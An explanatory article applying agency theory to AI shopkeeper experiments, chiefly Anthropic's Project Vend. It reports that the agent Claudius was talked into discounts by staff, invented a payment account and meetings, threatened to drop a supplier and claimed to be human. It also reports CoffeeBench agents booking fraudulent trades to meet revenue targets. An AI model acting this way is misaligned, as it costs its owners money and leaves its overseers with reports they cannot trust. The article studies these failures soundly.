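# AI shopkeeper experiments: Project Vend, Vending-Bench and the losses caused by unreliable agents

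## Agency loss from error and from self-interest

In an AI shopkeeper experiment, researchers put an AI agent (a language model with tools that let it take actions) in charge of a small shop and track its finances. Some of the shops are real, with a fridge and paying customers, and others are simulated. The agent picks the stock, sets the prices, writes to suppliers and answers customers, often for weeks. Since these trials began in 2025, agents have sold goods below cost, given needless discounts, told customers to pay into accounts that did not exist and, in some cases, stopped running the shop.

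When someone hired to run a business earns the owner less than it could, economists usually blame the hired person's self-interest. An AI agent may lose money simply because it makes mistakes. The difference matters to the owner because precautions against theft do little to prevent mistakes.

### The hired manager

Suppose a woman owns a corner shop and hires a man to run it. Economists call her the principal and him the agent, though "owner" is a plainer word for anyone who has an agent, human or artificial, run a shop. Agency loss is the difference between what a competent, loyal agent would have earned the owner and what her actual agent earns her. If such an agent would have earned her $1,000 a week and the man she hired earns her $700, her agency loss is $300 a week.

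A shop owner goes through her books to explain a $300 gap. Her manager has been pricing the cheese from last year's invoices and selling it for less than the wholesaler now charges, which accounts for $180. The other $120 is wine that he took home. The cheese is an incompetence loss, which comes from an agent's errors when he isn't seeking any gain for himself. The wine is a self-interest loss, which comes from an agent knowingly serving his own ends at the owner's expense. Both kinds of loss affect her bottom line in the same way, and she would need to know a good deal about the shop to tell them apart.

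### The able but selfish agent

The classical account of agency loss concerns self-interest. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) opens with a passage from Adam Smith, who doubted that company directors would watch over other people's money with the "anxious vigilance" they give their own. The paper defines an agency relationship as a contract in which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service and gives the agent some authority to make decisions. If both parties want to do as well for themselves as they can, the agent will not always choose what is best for the principal.

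Jensen and Meckling's owner can monitor the manager, which includes setting budgets and operating rules as well as counting the till, and she can give him incentives, such as a share of the profit. The manager can also spend something to reassure her, perhaps by leaving a deposit that he forfeits if he steals, which Jensen and Meckling called bonding. Even then, his decisions will usually differ somewhat from the ones best for her, and they called the money value of that difference the residual loss. They defined agency costs as the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and the residual loss. Agency loss in the corner shop corresponds to the residual loss alone, so it excludes monitoring costs such as a bookkeeper's fee for checking the till.

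Giving the manager a share of the profit discourages him from taking stock but does not stop him entirely. If he keeps a tenth of the profit, a bottle that cost the shop $10 costs him only $1 when he takes it home, so he takes it whenever it is worth more than $1 to him. In general, he takes an item when *v* > *s* × *c*, where *v* is what the item is worth to him, *s* is his share of the profit and *c* is what the item cost the shop. The owner then loses (1 − *s*) × *c*. With a larger share he takes less, but the owner gives up more of the profit, and at some point the reduction in losses is no longer worth it.

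This reasoning doesn't address the losses on the cheese, because the manager thinks the cheese is making money. If he is given half the profit, he will try harder to sell it, still below cost, unless the larger stake prompts him to check the invoices. The law professors Goshen and Squire (2016) point out this omission in *Principal Costs*, writing that the manager in the Jensen and Meckling model can be disloyal but "never makes honest mistakes".

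### Honest incompetence

Goshen and Squire split the costs of control into conflict costs, which come from self-interest, and competence costs, which come from honest mistakes and the effort of avoiding them. In their example, Don, an investor who knows little about finance, hires an expert, Peggy, to choose his shares. If Peggy picks a bad share because her method of valuing companies is flawed, Don loses money purely because of her incompetence. If her portfolio then lags the market and she assures him that it will recover, Don may not know whether she is skilled and honest or incompetent and hiding it. Because he knows little about finance, he is a poor judge of her work and can keep a bad manager or fire a good one. Goshen and Squire count those misjudgements as costs of the owner's incompetence.

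They also argue that the two sorts of loss need different remedies. Legal duties, such as a ban on self-dealing, work tolerably well against disloyalty because an owner can prove a breach in court. These duties work badly against poor judgement because a court struggles to tell an unwise decision from bad luck. The owner's main protection against incompetence is the power to replace the manager without proving anything.

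Hendry (2002), in *The principal's other problems*, had gone further by assuming that agents are honest and dutiful. His subtitle names two remaining sources of trouble, honest incompetence and "the specification of objectives". For example, a manager told to keep the customers happy may give everyone refunds. With one exception, Hendry's assumptions led to essentially the same predictions as the standard theory, and he suggested that effects commonly blamed on self-interest may come from delegation itself. The result is theoretical and gives no estimate of how much real agency loss comes from honest agents. But it implies that an owner who sees the pattern standard theory predicts can't conclude from that alone that her agent is cheating.

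Jensen (1994), in *Self-Interest, Altruism, Incentives, & Agency Theory*, conceded that his 1976 account with Meckling had discussed only one source of agency costs, conflicts of interest between people. He added a second, failures of self-control, in which people harm themselves as well as those around them. In his view such behaviour is systematic, neither random nor done for gain. He also warned against treating kindness as a cure. He defined a perfect agent as one who decides with no concern for his own preferences and only for those of the person he serves, and a generous person need not do this. For example, a manager who gives bread to every hungry caller is generous at the owner's expense.

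Papers on AI agents differ in how closely they tie agency loss to self-interest. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) treats agency loss as the AI counterpart of Jensen and Meckling's residual loss and holds that an agent's divergence from its owner's wishes "does not require psychological self-interest". *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) leans toward self-interest. It concerns systems in which one AI agent hands out subtasks to others, and it relies partly on evidence of scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend. Neither position settles why a shop loses money, since the same agent can make mistakes one day and deceive the next. Each loss has to be examined separately.

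### Measuring a loss against a benchmark

Any figure for agency loss depends on what the owner could have had instead. A shop next to a free canteen may lose money without any agency loss, because nobody could have made it profitable. Agency loss may also be large in a profitable shop. If a customer offers $50 for an item the manager could buy for $10, and the manager forgets to reply, the owner misses a $40 profit that the accounts don't record.

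Jensen and Meckling measured the loss against the decisions that would maximise the owner's welfare, a standard no human shopkeeper meets. A more useful standard is what a competent, loyal manager would have earned in the same shop. The manager has to be both, because Jensen's perfect agent is loyal by definition but might still price the cheese from the wrong invoice. The same shop means the same customers, wholesale prices and opening cash, and it ought to mean the same tools. If the owner never gave her manager a way to look up current costs, she is responsible for part of the cheese loss, and comparing him with a manager who has a stock-control system would make him look worse than he is.

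Nobody can observe the benchmark directly. In a simulation, researchers can at least put other managers, human or artificial, through the identical month. In a real shop they have to estimate the benchmark, which makes the agency loss just as uncertain. If the benchmark is between $900 and $1,100, an income of $700 means an agency loss of $200 to $400. Individual losses are often more certain than the total. For example, whatever the best manager would have earned overall, he would not have sold cheese below cost without a good reason, such as clearing stock before it spoiled.

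### Four questions for sorting a loss

Once there is a loss to explain, four questions help to decide which kind it is.

1. Who gained?
2. Did the agent know that it was losing the owner's money?
3. Does the loss shrink with better information, or with more pressure?
4. Does it vary widely between identical runs?

The first step in telling self-interest from error is to check who gained, because this is usually the easiest. A loss from self-interest must benefit the agent or someone the agent favours. Shop wine in the manager's kitchen therefore suggests self-interest much more strongly than cheese sold cheaply to strangers. But a manager can gain by accident, for example by miscounting his own wages. He can also act out of self-interest without leaving any trace in the stockroom, for example by shirking to have an easy afternoon. If an agent's conduct hurts customers, suppliers or rivals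 but profits the owner, the third-party harm may be serious, but it is not an agency loss because the owner has lost nothing.

A manager who steals from the owner knows he is doing so, while one who loses money through an honest mistake does not. Evidence of what a human manager knew is usually indirect, such as a second set of books. An AI agent leaves more evidence because researchers can read its messages and notes, although what it writes about a decision may not be what produced it. A manager can also knowingly cause a loss without gaining from it. If he cannot say no to a pleading customer, he may know that the discount comes out of the owner's pocket and get nothing for it himself. This is closer to Jensen's cases of failed self-control than to theft or an honest mistake. AI agents can similarly be so eager to please that they grant customers' requests at the owner's expense, and whether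 this counts as an error is debatable.

Supplying information or applying pressure can help show whether a loss comes from error or self-interest. If the cheese loss disappears once the manager has this year's invoices, he didn't know the current costs. If wine stops vanishing once there is a camera over the shelf, he was stealing it. For an AI agent, the information might be a tool that displays the cost of each item, and the pressure might be a stern instruction or a supervisor that reviews its decisions. The test is imperfect because pressure can also cure carelessness, which is half error and half shirking, and a supervisor who refuses bad prices will block both dishonest and foolish ones. The most informative result is a loss that continues under pressure but disappears when the agent gets a fact it lacked, which points to error.

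The question about repetition is one that no owner of a corner shop can ask, because she cannot give the same manager the same month twice. A simulation allows it. A run is one complete play-through of a simulation by one model, and researchers can start as many as they can afford. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied the idea to exam questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires, in most cases with at least 30 attempts at each item. They split a model's error into bias, the part that repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance, the part that changes:

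error = bias² + variance

Consistent failure, on their reading, looks like the pursuit of a wrong goal, and scattered failure looks like an industrial accident.

For example, suppose two shop managers each play five runs against a benchmark of $1,000. One earns $700 every time, and the other earns $1,000 four times and loses $500 once. Both average $700, so their average agency loss is $300. But if error is measured as the average squared gap from the benchmark, variance accounts for none of the first manager's error, which is the same in every run, and four-fifths of the second's, which comes entirely from one bad run.

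Hägele and colleagues found that in nearly all their settings, the share of error due to variance rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Running a shop takes many actions, so this result gives some reason to expect losses like the second manager's. It is weak evidence about motive, though, because honest mistakes can be consistent. A manager who always uses last year's invoices by mistake will lose the same amount in every run.

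*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) also describes a defect in the measure. When a model's most common answer to a question is right, the formula sets the bias to almost zero and counts the whole error as variance, however rarely the model errs. A manager who stole the same bottle one week in ten would therefore be classed as only making mistakes. The choice of measure can even reverse a trend. For two families of models, the original measure was higher for the largest model than for the smallest, while four alternative measures were all lower. Variation between runs is therefore worth recording, but it cannot show whether an agent's losses come from error or self-interest without answers to the other three questions.

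### The shop experiments

The best-known of the real shops was in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic ran it with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company that had already built Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business for testing whether language models can work for long periods without human help. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius ran a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad checkout for about a month in the spring of 2025. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves and, unknown to Claudius, also played the wholesaler. The instructions told Claudius that it owned the business and that its task was to make a profit, but in the economists' sense it was the agent, running the shop for the people who had set it up. The shop failed to make money, and although Anthropic had some reason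 to be lenient with its own product, it wrote that it would not hire Claudius for the job.

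## Project Vend's first month: how an AI shopkeeper lost money

Claudius started with about $1,000 and short instructions to buy popular products from wholesalers and stock them. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. According to the instructions, each slot in the machine held about 10 of a product and the storeroom about 30, and Claudius was not to order far more than that. Andon Labs charged an hourly fee for physical work such as restocking but answered questions for free. Anthropic also told Claudius it could sell more unusual things than office snacks and drinks.

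### The shop and its customers

Claudius could search the web, change the prices at the iPad checkout and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging program. It had an email tool for ordering stock and requesting labour, but its emails went only to Andon Labs, whose staff replied as the wholesaler. Anthropic also gave it a note-taking tool, because the shop's full history would not have fitted in its context window, the limited amount of text a language model can take into account at one time. Claudius had to write down whatever it would need later, such as balances and cash-flow forecasts.

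Claudius could not spend money unsupervised. Axel Backlund, co-founder of Andon Labs, said in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Autonomous Organizations* that the shop's bank balance was an entry in the company's own database and that a person looked at every large purchase. He said the reviewers were lenient but would have stopped a $6,000 metal cube, for example. With this check, the shop probably lost less than an agent with a real bank card might have.

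Backlund and Petersson built the first version in about three days, mostly by reusing Vending-Bench's code, they recalled in *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview. They expected Claudius to study which snacks sold and adjust the stock. They had not designed the shop to take special orders, but staff began requesting items on Slack, and the shop got an account on Venmo, a payment app, so that they could pay. Petersson had wanted Claudius to behave like an entrepreneur, who might wait for five more people to ask for a product before stocking it, but it behaved like an assistant and fetched whatever anyone asked for.

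The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. On the day Anthropic published its report, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the set-up first made him think of gullibility and wonder whether Anthropic could trust its staff not to trick the machine. Petersson and Backlund disagreed about how much such customers distort the results. Petersson thought a simulation was a better guide to how an agent would run an ordinary vending machine than a real machine in an AI company, where researchers treat the agent as a mascot to play with. Backlund expected people to meddle with any AI agent they can chat to. If Petersson is right, Claudius would have given fewer discounts in an ordinary office, though it might have set its prices just as carelessly.

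### Missed sales and bad prices

One employee offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online in the US for $15. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind for future stocking decisions. Taking the order would have earned about $85 before delivery costs, a lot for a shop that started with $1,000, but the missed profit doesn't appear in the shop's balance.

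Claudius lost money more visibly on metal cubes. An employee asked, as a joke, for a cube of tungsten, which is so dense that even a small cube is surprisingly heavy. Colleagues took up the joke, and Claudius ordered about 40, TIME reported, roughly a third more than its instructions said the storeroom could hold of any one product. It quoted prices without research and sold most of the cubes for less than it had paid. A competent manager might have profited from them, since people may pay well over cost for a joke paperweight, and Anthropic described such items as potentially high-margin.

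The set-up was partly responsible for the losses on tungsten cubes. Anthropic later changed the inventory system so that Claudius could always see what it had paid for an item, which implies that in the first month it sometimes could not. But Claudius had a web search tool throughout, and could have used it to find a rough price before quoting its own.

Claudius took payments through Venmo, and for a time it also told customers to pay an account that it had invented. If no such account existed, the payment would fail, and the customer would either go without or take the goods without paying. If the account belonged to a stranger, the stranger would get the money. Anthropic did not say which of these happened, or how much the shop lost.

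Gideon Lewis-Kraus's New Yorker article on Anthropic, *What Is Claude?*, gives a different version, in which Claudius itself paid money into the invented account and ran short of cash as a result. Anthropic's version is more plausible because Claudius could not make payments without a human.

The shop sold cans of Coke Zero for $3.00 next to an employee fridge that held the same drink for free. A customer pointed this out, and Claudius kept selling it at that price. Unsold cans cost little until they expire, but they tie up cash and fill a slot that a competent manager would have used for something the staff could not get for free.

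Claudius kept track of its stock and reordered when it ran low, but it raised a price in response to high demand only once all month, when it moved Sumo Citrus, a large, easily peeled mandarin, from $2.50 to $2.95. That 18% rise would bring in an extra $4.50 on a full slot of ten fruit. The decision was sensible, and a better manager would have made others like it, but missing a handful of such rises on cheap snacks would have cost the shop much less than ignoring the offer for the Irn-Bru.

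### Discounts and free items

Over Slack, employees talked Claudius into issuing many discount codes, which many other people then used to lower prices it had already quoted them. Kevin Troy, who worked on the project at Anthropic, told TIME that Claudius often gave in to appeals to fairness, such as a customer complaining that a colleague had a code and they did not. According to Lewis-Kraus, other employees made up their own codes, and one of them got 100% off. He said in a Texas Public Radio interview, *Do the people building the AI chatbot Claude understand what they've created?* (2026), that some claimed Anthropic had given them a special influencer code.

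Claudius gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. Petersson recalled that one customer got free crisps by claiming to be poor and to have lost his food stamps. Backlund noticed that Claudius usually resisted tricks that took only one or two messages but always believed customers who built up a false story over ten or more. CBS News reported in November 2025 that one employee got $200 out of Claudius by saying it had earlier promised a discount, though this may have happened after the first month.

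Claudius also offered all Anthropic employees a standing 25% discount. One employee questioned this, saying that 99% of its customers were Anthropic employees. A discount limited to a small group can attract people who would not otherwise buy, but this one lowered prices for nearly every customer.

To illustrate with invented prices, suppose a snack costs the shop $2.40 and Claudius sells it for $3.00, a profit of 60 cents. With 25% off, an employee pays $2.25 and the shop loses 15 cents. If 100 people each buy one snack and 99 of them are employees, the shop loses $14.85 on the employees and earns 60 cents from the one outsider, for a total loss of $14.25. Without the discount, it would have earned $60. Selling more snacks to the same mix of customers would increase the loss.

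In general, a discount loses money on an item whenever

*d* > (*p* − *c*) / *p*

where *d* is the discount as a fraction, *p* is the full price and *c* is what the item cost the shop. For the snack, the right-hand side is 0.60 / 3.00, or 20%, so a 25% discount is too big and a 15% discount would still leave a small profit. Claudius could have kept the 25% discount and its 60 cents by raising the full price to $4.00, and employees would then have paid $3.00. Giving one snack away costs the shop $2.40, as much as it earns on four full-price sales.

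Anthropic did not publish Claudius's costs and mark-ups, so outsiders cannot tell whether the real discount pushed ordinary snacks below cost or only reduced the profit on them. The difference would matter to the shop's survival, but the discount caused an agency loss either way.

### Why the discounts came back

Claudius replied to the employee's criticism with "You make an excellent point!" and described the opportunities and challenges of having so many customers from one company. After more discussion, it announced a plan to simplify its prices and abolish the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

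Poor memory could explain this. Claudius relied on its notes to carry decisions from one week to the next, and Anthropic listed learning and memory among the main difficulties of the first month. If the new policy was missing from the notes, or Claudius did not check them, it would have answered requests for codes without the information that it had abolished them.

Another possibility is that Claudius still had the policy but failed to apply it when someone asked for a favour. Petersson had seen something similar when people tried to trick AI agents into illegal or improper acts. The model could recognise that an act was wrong when asked directly, but would not notice when someone was leading it into that act. Claudius could likewise discuss its pricing sensibly with an employee who raised the subject and still give a discount to the next person who wanted one.

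The fix depends on which explanation is right. Better notes would help an agent that forgets its policy, but one that remembers the policy and gives in anyway needs a firmer barrier, such as a checkout that blocks sales below cost. Anthropic speculated that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to agree to requests, which would support the second explanation. It proposed stronger instructions and regular reviews of the shop's results as short-term remedies.

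### The identity episode

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius mentioned a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to look for "alternative options for restocking services". Backlund attributed some of the hostility to his own very short messages. Claudius wrote formal business emails and objected to his unprofessional manner. According to Lewis-Kraus, Claudius wrote that it had telephoned Andon Labs' main office to complain, and Backlund answered that the company had no main office. Overnight, Claudius also claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*, to sign its contract with Andon Labs.

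By the next morning Claudius was telling customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. TIME reported that it wrote to one employee that it was standing at the vending machine and would stay there until 10:30. Employees replied that a language model cannot wear clothes or make deliveries, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

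It was 1 April, but neither company had planned a joke. Claudius's notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic security that never took place, at which it supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was a real person as an April Fool's prank. Claudius gave staff this explanation, apologised and went back to running the shop. Petersson recalled that the episode had lasted more than 36 hours.

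Anthropic wrote that it did not understand what had set off the episode. It acknowledged that parts of the set-up were somewhat deceptive. For instance, Claudius was using Slack, although its instructions had described email. Petersson guessed that the claim to be human began in the argument with Backlund and spread into the conversations Claudius was having with customers at the same time. He also suggested that the invented meeting ended the episode because its text cancelled out the effect of the earlier messages, though he said he was no expert on this. Neither company reported testing these ideas.

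Nobody estimated what the episode cost either. A customer who went to meet Claudius at the machine would have found nobody there, and the shelves could have run empty if Claudius had carried out its threat to drop the people who restocked them. Anthropic saw a larger danger in an economy with many such agents, because agents built on the same model might go wrong in the same way at the same time. The episode also shows the risk of using an agent's notes as evidence of what it knew, since a researcher who had only Claudius's notes would have wrongly concluded that Anthropic's security team had played a prank on it.

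### What Claudius did well

Claudius was good at finding products. When staff asked for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products, and it found many other specialities that staff requested. It also followed a customer's suggestion to take orders in advance, and announced a "Custom Concierge" service on Slack. Advance orders protect a shop from buying stock that nobody wants, but the shop still loses money if it quotes a price below cost.

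Claudius refused employees' requests for methamphetamine, fentanyl and medieval weapons, and it refused to give instructions for making harmful substances. It gave in over a discount code, so its trouble with discounts was not a general inability to refuse. Unlike a request for methamphetamine, a request for a cheaper snack sounds reasonable, and the harm becomes clear only when someone adds up what the shop has paid and received.

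Claudius noticed that customers wanted tungsten cubes, found a supplier and got the cubes to the office, as a good shopkeeper would. But it didn't check the cost, so the shop lost more money as it supplied more cubes.

### The net-value chart

Anthropic published one financial record of the month, a chart of the shop's net value. The chart runs from 13 March to 17 April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. The value fell after Claudius bought the metal cubes, recovered briefly and then dropped sharply. TIME reported an overall fall from $1,000 to just under $800, while Inc. read the final value as about $770. The shop therefore lost between $200 and $230, or a little over a fifth of its opening value.

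Anthropic attributed the steepest drop to buying a lot of metal cubes that Claudius would then sell for less than it had paid. Buying stock does not normally change a business's net worth, because it swaps cash for goods of the same value. The chart probably valued the cubes at the lower price Claudius was going to charge, so the loss appeared before they were all sold. Lewis-Kraus wrote that selling cubes at cut prices reduced the shop's net worth by 17% on a single day in April. That would be about $170, most of the month's loss, if the shop was still worth about $1,000 that morning, and less if its value had already fallen.

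The chart does not show how much of the loss came from each of the cubes, discounts, free items and invented payment details. Anthropic did not publish sales totals, what Claudius paid for its stock or how many items it gave away. It also did not say how much labour Claudius bought from Andon Labs, or whether net value included the cost of running the model. Any of these could change the size of the loss, and the running cost could change it a good deal.

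There is also no benchmark for Claudius's performance, because nobody else ran the shop that month. Leaving the $1,000 unspent would have been better than Claudius's result, so its agency loss was at least $200, unless the free drinks in a nearby fridge would have made even a competent manager lose money. The $85 Claudius could have made on the Irn-Bru would have covered about 40% of the loss, so a careful human could probably at least have broken even.

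### Sorting the losses

Claudius gained nothing from these losses, since it drew no wage and had no account of its own to move money into. Customers benefited from the discounts, free items and cheap cubes, but nobody benefited when Claudius ignored the offer for the Irn-Bru. It gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, which looks more like eagerness to please than favouritism.

Claudius priced the cubes without looking up their cost, so it probably did not know it was losing money on them. Ignorance is a less likely explanation for the discounts, because Claudius had agreed in writing that they made little sense and then started offering them again. That makes the discounts a borderline case of error, more like a manager giving in to a pleading customer than one relying on last year's invoices.

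The first month offers little evidence on whether information or pressure would have reduced the losses, because Anthropic did not vary either in a controlled way. The employee's criticism of the discounts supplied a little of both, but the improvement lasted only days. Results improved after Anthropic later changed the model, tools and instructions. Petersson told Fortune (2026) that six months on, the shop was doing so well that it had started to get boring.

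Anthropic ran the month only once, so it is unknown whether the losses would vary between identical runs. Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, gave discounts repeatedly, so a second run would probably have included them too. It started buying tungsten cubes because of one employee's joke, and with different customers it might never have bought any.

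## Project Vend's second phase: which changes cut the losses

Anthropic and Andon Labs kept the shop open after its first month and kept changing it for the rest of 2025. By December, when Anthropic reported on this second phase, the shop had mostly stopped losing money. Some changes gave Claudius facts or routines it had lacked, and another put it under a boss who demanded profits. Comparing them gives a rough answer to a question the first month didn't settle: whether better information or more pressure would reduce the losses.

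### What Anthropic changed

Claudius moved from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also revised Claudius's instructions, but it did not train a model specially for shopkeeping or add new defences against customers' tricks. Most of the other changes were to the scaffolding, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and procedures that enable a model to do a job.

| Change | What it did | First-month problem |
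|---|---|---|
| Costs in the inventory records | Showed Claudius at all times what it had paid for each item | Sales below cost |
| Web browser and deeper search | Let Claudius check prices and delivery terms on websites and compare suppliers | Prices quoted without research |
| Compulsory checks | Made Claudius look up price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product | Low quotes and optimistic delivery dates |
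| Payment links | Let Claudius collect the money before it ordered | Customers who might not pay |
| Customer records | Tracked customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders | Poor memory |
| Seymour Cash, a "CEO" agent | Set targets and ruled on Claudius's financial decisions | Discounts and free items |
| Clothius, a merchandise agent | Designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other custom goods | One agent doing every job |
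| New sites | Added a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London | None |

Claudius still could not pay for anything without a human. Backlund told Latent Space that Andon Labs also split it into parallel branches because a single agent had been jumping between about ten Slack conversations at once. Each branch handled one conversation, and the branches shared some memory so that customers still seemed to be talking to one shopkeeper.

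Petersson said in the same interview that Claudius did not put the finances first, so he and Backlund prompted a second agent, Cash, to put profit ahead of everything else. Cash could set Claudius goals, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in their shared Slack channel.

In one message, Cash required its own approval for all financial decisions and banned any price with a margin under 50%, which means charging at least twice what an item cost. Cash also set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter. It reported revenue so far of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, but the gap was actually about $64 larger.

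### When the profits came

The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes an Anthropic chart of weekly results for all the sites combined, in which the shop lost heavily in April and May 2025 and made a profit every week from October. In an Anthropic video, transcribed in Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*, a staff member says that the business made "a modest amount of money" over the second part of the experiment. Anthropic did not say whether these profits accounted for the cost of running the models.

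The timing makes it less likely that Cash, the CEO agent, cut the losses. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), dated 28 August, covers seven vending machines at AI companies and similar firms, with more than $14,000 in total sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly stepped in. One deployment already had a CEO agent over two others, matching the arrangement of Cash, Claudius and Clothius, and those agents had worked together for months. Steady profits came only in October. Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so the new model fits the timing better than Cash does, though Anthropic did not say when the shop switched.

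Some products kept losing money. The best-selling item, a stress ball with Anthropic's logo, had a margin of over 40%, according to The Decoder, but hats with the shop's own name sold at a 50% loss. If that figure is a share of the selling price, a hat sold for $10 had cost $15. Anthropic was not sure why the hats were priced so low. Some types of tungsten cube did turn a profit, and this became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave logos itself.

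### Fewer discounts, more refunds

After Cash became the shop's CEO, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Cash also refused more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat a customer leniently. But it approved about eight such requests for every one it refused, and refunds tripled and store credits doubled while it was CEO. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable despite Cash's management.

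Cash approved eight requests for each one it refused, or about 89% of them. It refused more than 100, so it must have approved roughly 800 or more. If Claudius had sent Cash 100 discounts and Cash had treated them like other requests, it would have approved about 89, reducing discounts by about 11%.

Cash could still have caused the whole 80% fall if nearly all the requests it refused were for discounts. For example, if 125 of 900 requests were for discounts and Cash refused 100 of those, discounts would have dropped by 80% even though Cash approved every other request. Anthropic did not break the requests down by type. The need for approval may also have discouraged Claudius from proposing discounts, and Anthropic gave some of the credit to better prompts.

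A customer whose order never arrives should get the money back, so a high approval rate is not always bad management. But an unearned refund costs the shop more than a discount on the same item. The snack in the earlier example costs the shop $2.40 and sells for $3.00. A 25% discount gives up 75 cents of revenue, and a full refund gives up all $3.00. If the customer keeps the snack, the shop loses 15 cents on the discounted sale and $2.40 on the refunded one. A store credit costs the shop the goods that the customer later takes for it, and nothing if the customer never uses it.

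Whether the shop saved money by swapping discounts for refunds depends on how many refunds it was giving before. Suppose it had been giving 100 discounts of 25% on $3.00 snacks. Cutting them by 80% saves 80 × $0.75, or $60. If it had also been giving *R* refunds, tripling them costs an extra 2*R* × $3.00, which equals the savings when *R* is 10. If Claudius had been giving more than one refund for every ten discounts, the shop would have lost more money under Cash, leaving aside the free items and store credits.

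### Procedure and pressure

Anthropic counted the mandatory checks on price and delivery time among its most effective changes. Customers faced higher prices and longer waits, but the quotes were more realistic. Anthropic compared the checks to bureaucracy in a human-run company, where a checklist preserves what earlier staff learned from their mistakes.

The checks addressed the cause of the below-cost sales. In the first month, nothing had made Claudius look up an item's cost before quoting a price. With the cost in its context window, it only has to add a margin. It also doesn't have to refuse customers, which it did badly, because they can decide against buying once they hear a realistic price.

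Agents sometimes made bad decisions even when they had the relevant information. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that an agent in one of the real shops tried to buy five items at about $500 each, but the order failed because the account held only about $1,600. The agent then bought three, which left it with around $100.

Research on other tasks also gives little reason to expect pressure to help much. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) added threats and offers of money to the prompts of five models, ranging from a $1,000 tip to a warning that the model would be shut down unless it answered perfectly. Each model attempted 198 PhD-level science questions and 100 engineering questions 25 times under each prompt. Overall accuracy barely changed, although accuracy on single questions rose by as much as 36 percentage points or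 fell by as much as 35. The shutdown warning lowered some scores because the models discussed the warning instead of answering the question. The questions tested whether models could work out the right answer, so the results are more relevant to Claudius's pricing mistakes than to its readiness to give discounts.

Pressure to hit a target can also make an agent lose money on purpose. Cash's quarterly goal was for revenue, and a shop can raise its revenue by selling below cost. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulated a coffee trade in which the agents running two rival roasting firms were told they would lose their jobs if they missed a revenue target. Some pairs of agents sold each other the same goods at absurd prices so that both could book the revenue. Adding one sentence that either warned of an audit or forbade fraud stopped those trades, but the agents then pursued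 the target in other ways, such as selling below cost. Claudius had less reason to behave this way, because the *CoffeeBench* agents had been told that profit would not count, whereas Cash also had its rule about margins.

Andon Labs found that one kind of pressure helped. Agents paid more attention to the finances when Andon Labs staff or well-meaning customers reminded them of their profit goal and asked whether their plans were feasible. One agent that was selling everything for $1 asked Andon Labs for guidance after someone questioned the sums. Besides applying pressure, these reminders brought the shop's finances back into the recent conversation. They also came from people who could see what was wrong with the plan, which Cash often could not.

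The below-cost prices look like honest mistakes, since they became less common once Claudius had the costs and had to look at them. The discounts are still harder to classify, because under pressure much of Claudius's generosity seems to have shifted to refunds and credits.

### A boss with the same blind spots

Cash and Claudius shared many weaknesses, which Anthropic attributed to their running on the same underlying model. In the video Learning Library transcribes, a staff member suggests that Claude as CEO and Claude as store manager were "just too similar".

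Backlund told Latent Space that Cash was strict about margins at first but gradually became less so. Claudius would reply that a certain customer was in a difficult situation and deserved a discount, and Cash would agree to make an exception. After enough messages, the two held the same view. Petersson guessed that both were still helpful assistants underneath, and that they drifted back to their trained behavior as hours of their own conversation filled the context window.

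A supervisor is useful only if it doesn't repeat the mistakes it is meant to catch. Suppose Claudius would grant 200 requests it should refuse. A supervisor that approves a fifth of them lets 40 through, while one that shares Claudius's judgement and approves four-fifths lets 160 through, and the owner still pays for both agents.

Different models already share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, as did more accurate models. When one model graded the others' answers, it overrated weaker models, especially closely related ones, because it accepted any wrong answer that it would have given too.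 Two copies of one model that differ only in their prompts would presumably share even more mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so using another company's model would not fully solve the problem.

Discussion between Claudius and Cash may have made matters worse. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) cites research in which agents that deferred to one another agreed too early and were less accurate than a single agent. It concludes that a model does better correcting its own work alone than debating with copies of itself without guidance. That resembles the difference between Claudius checking a price on a website and discussing it with Cash.

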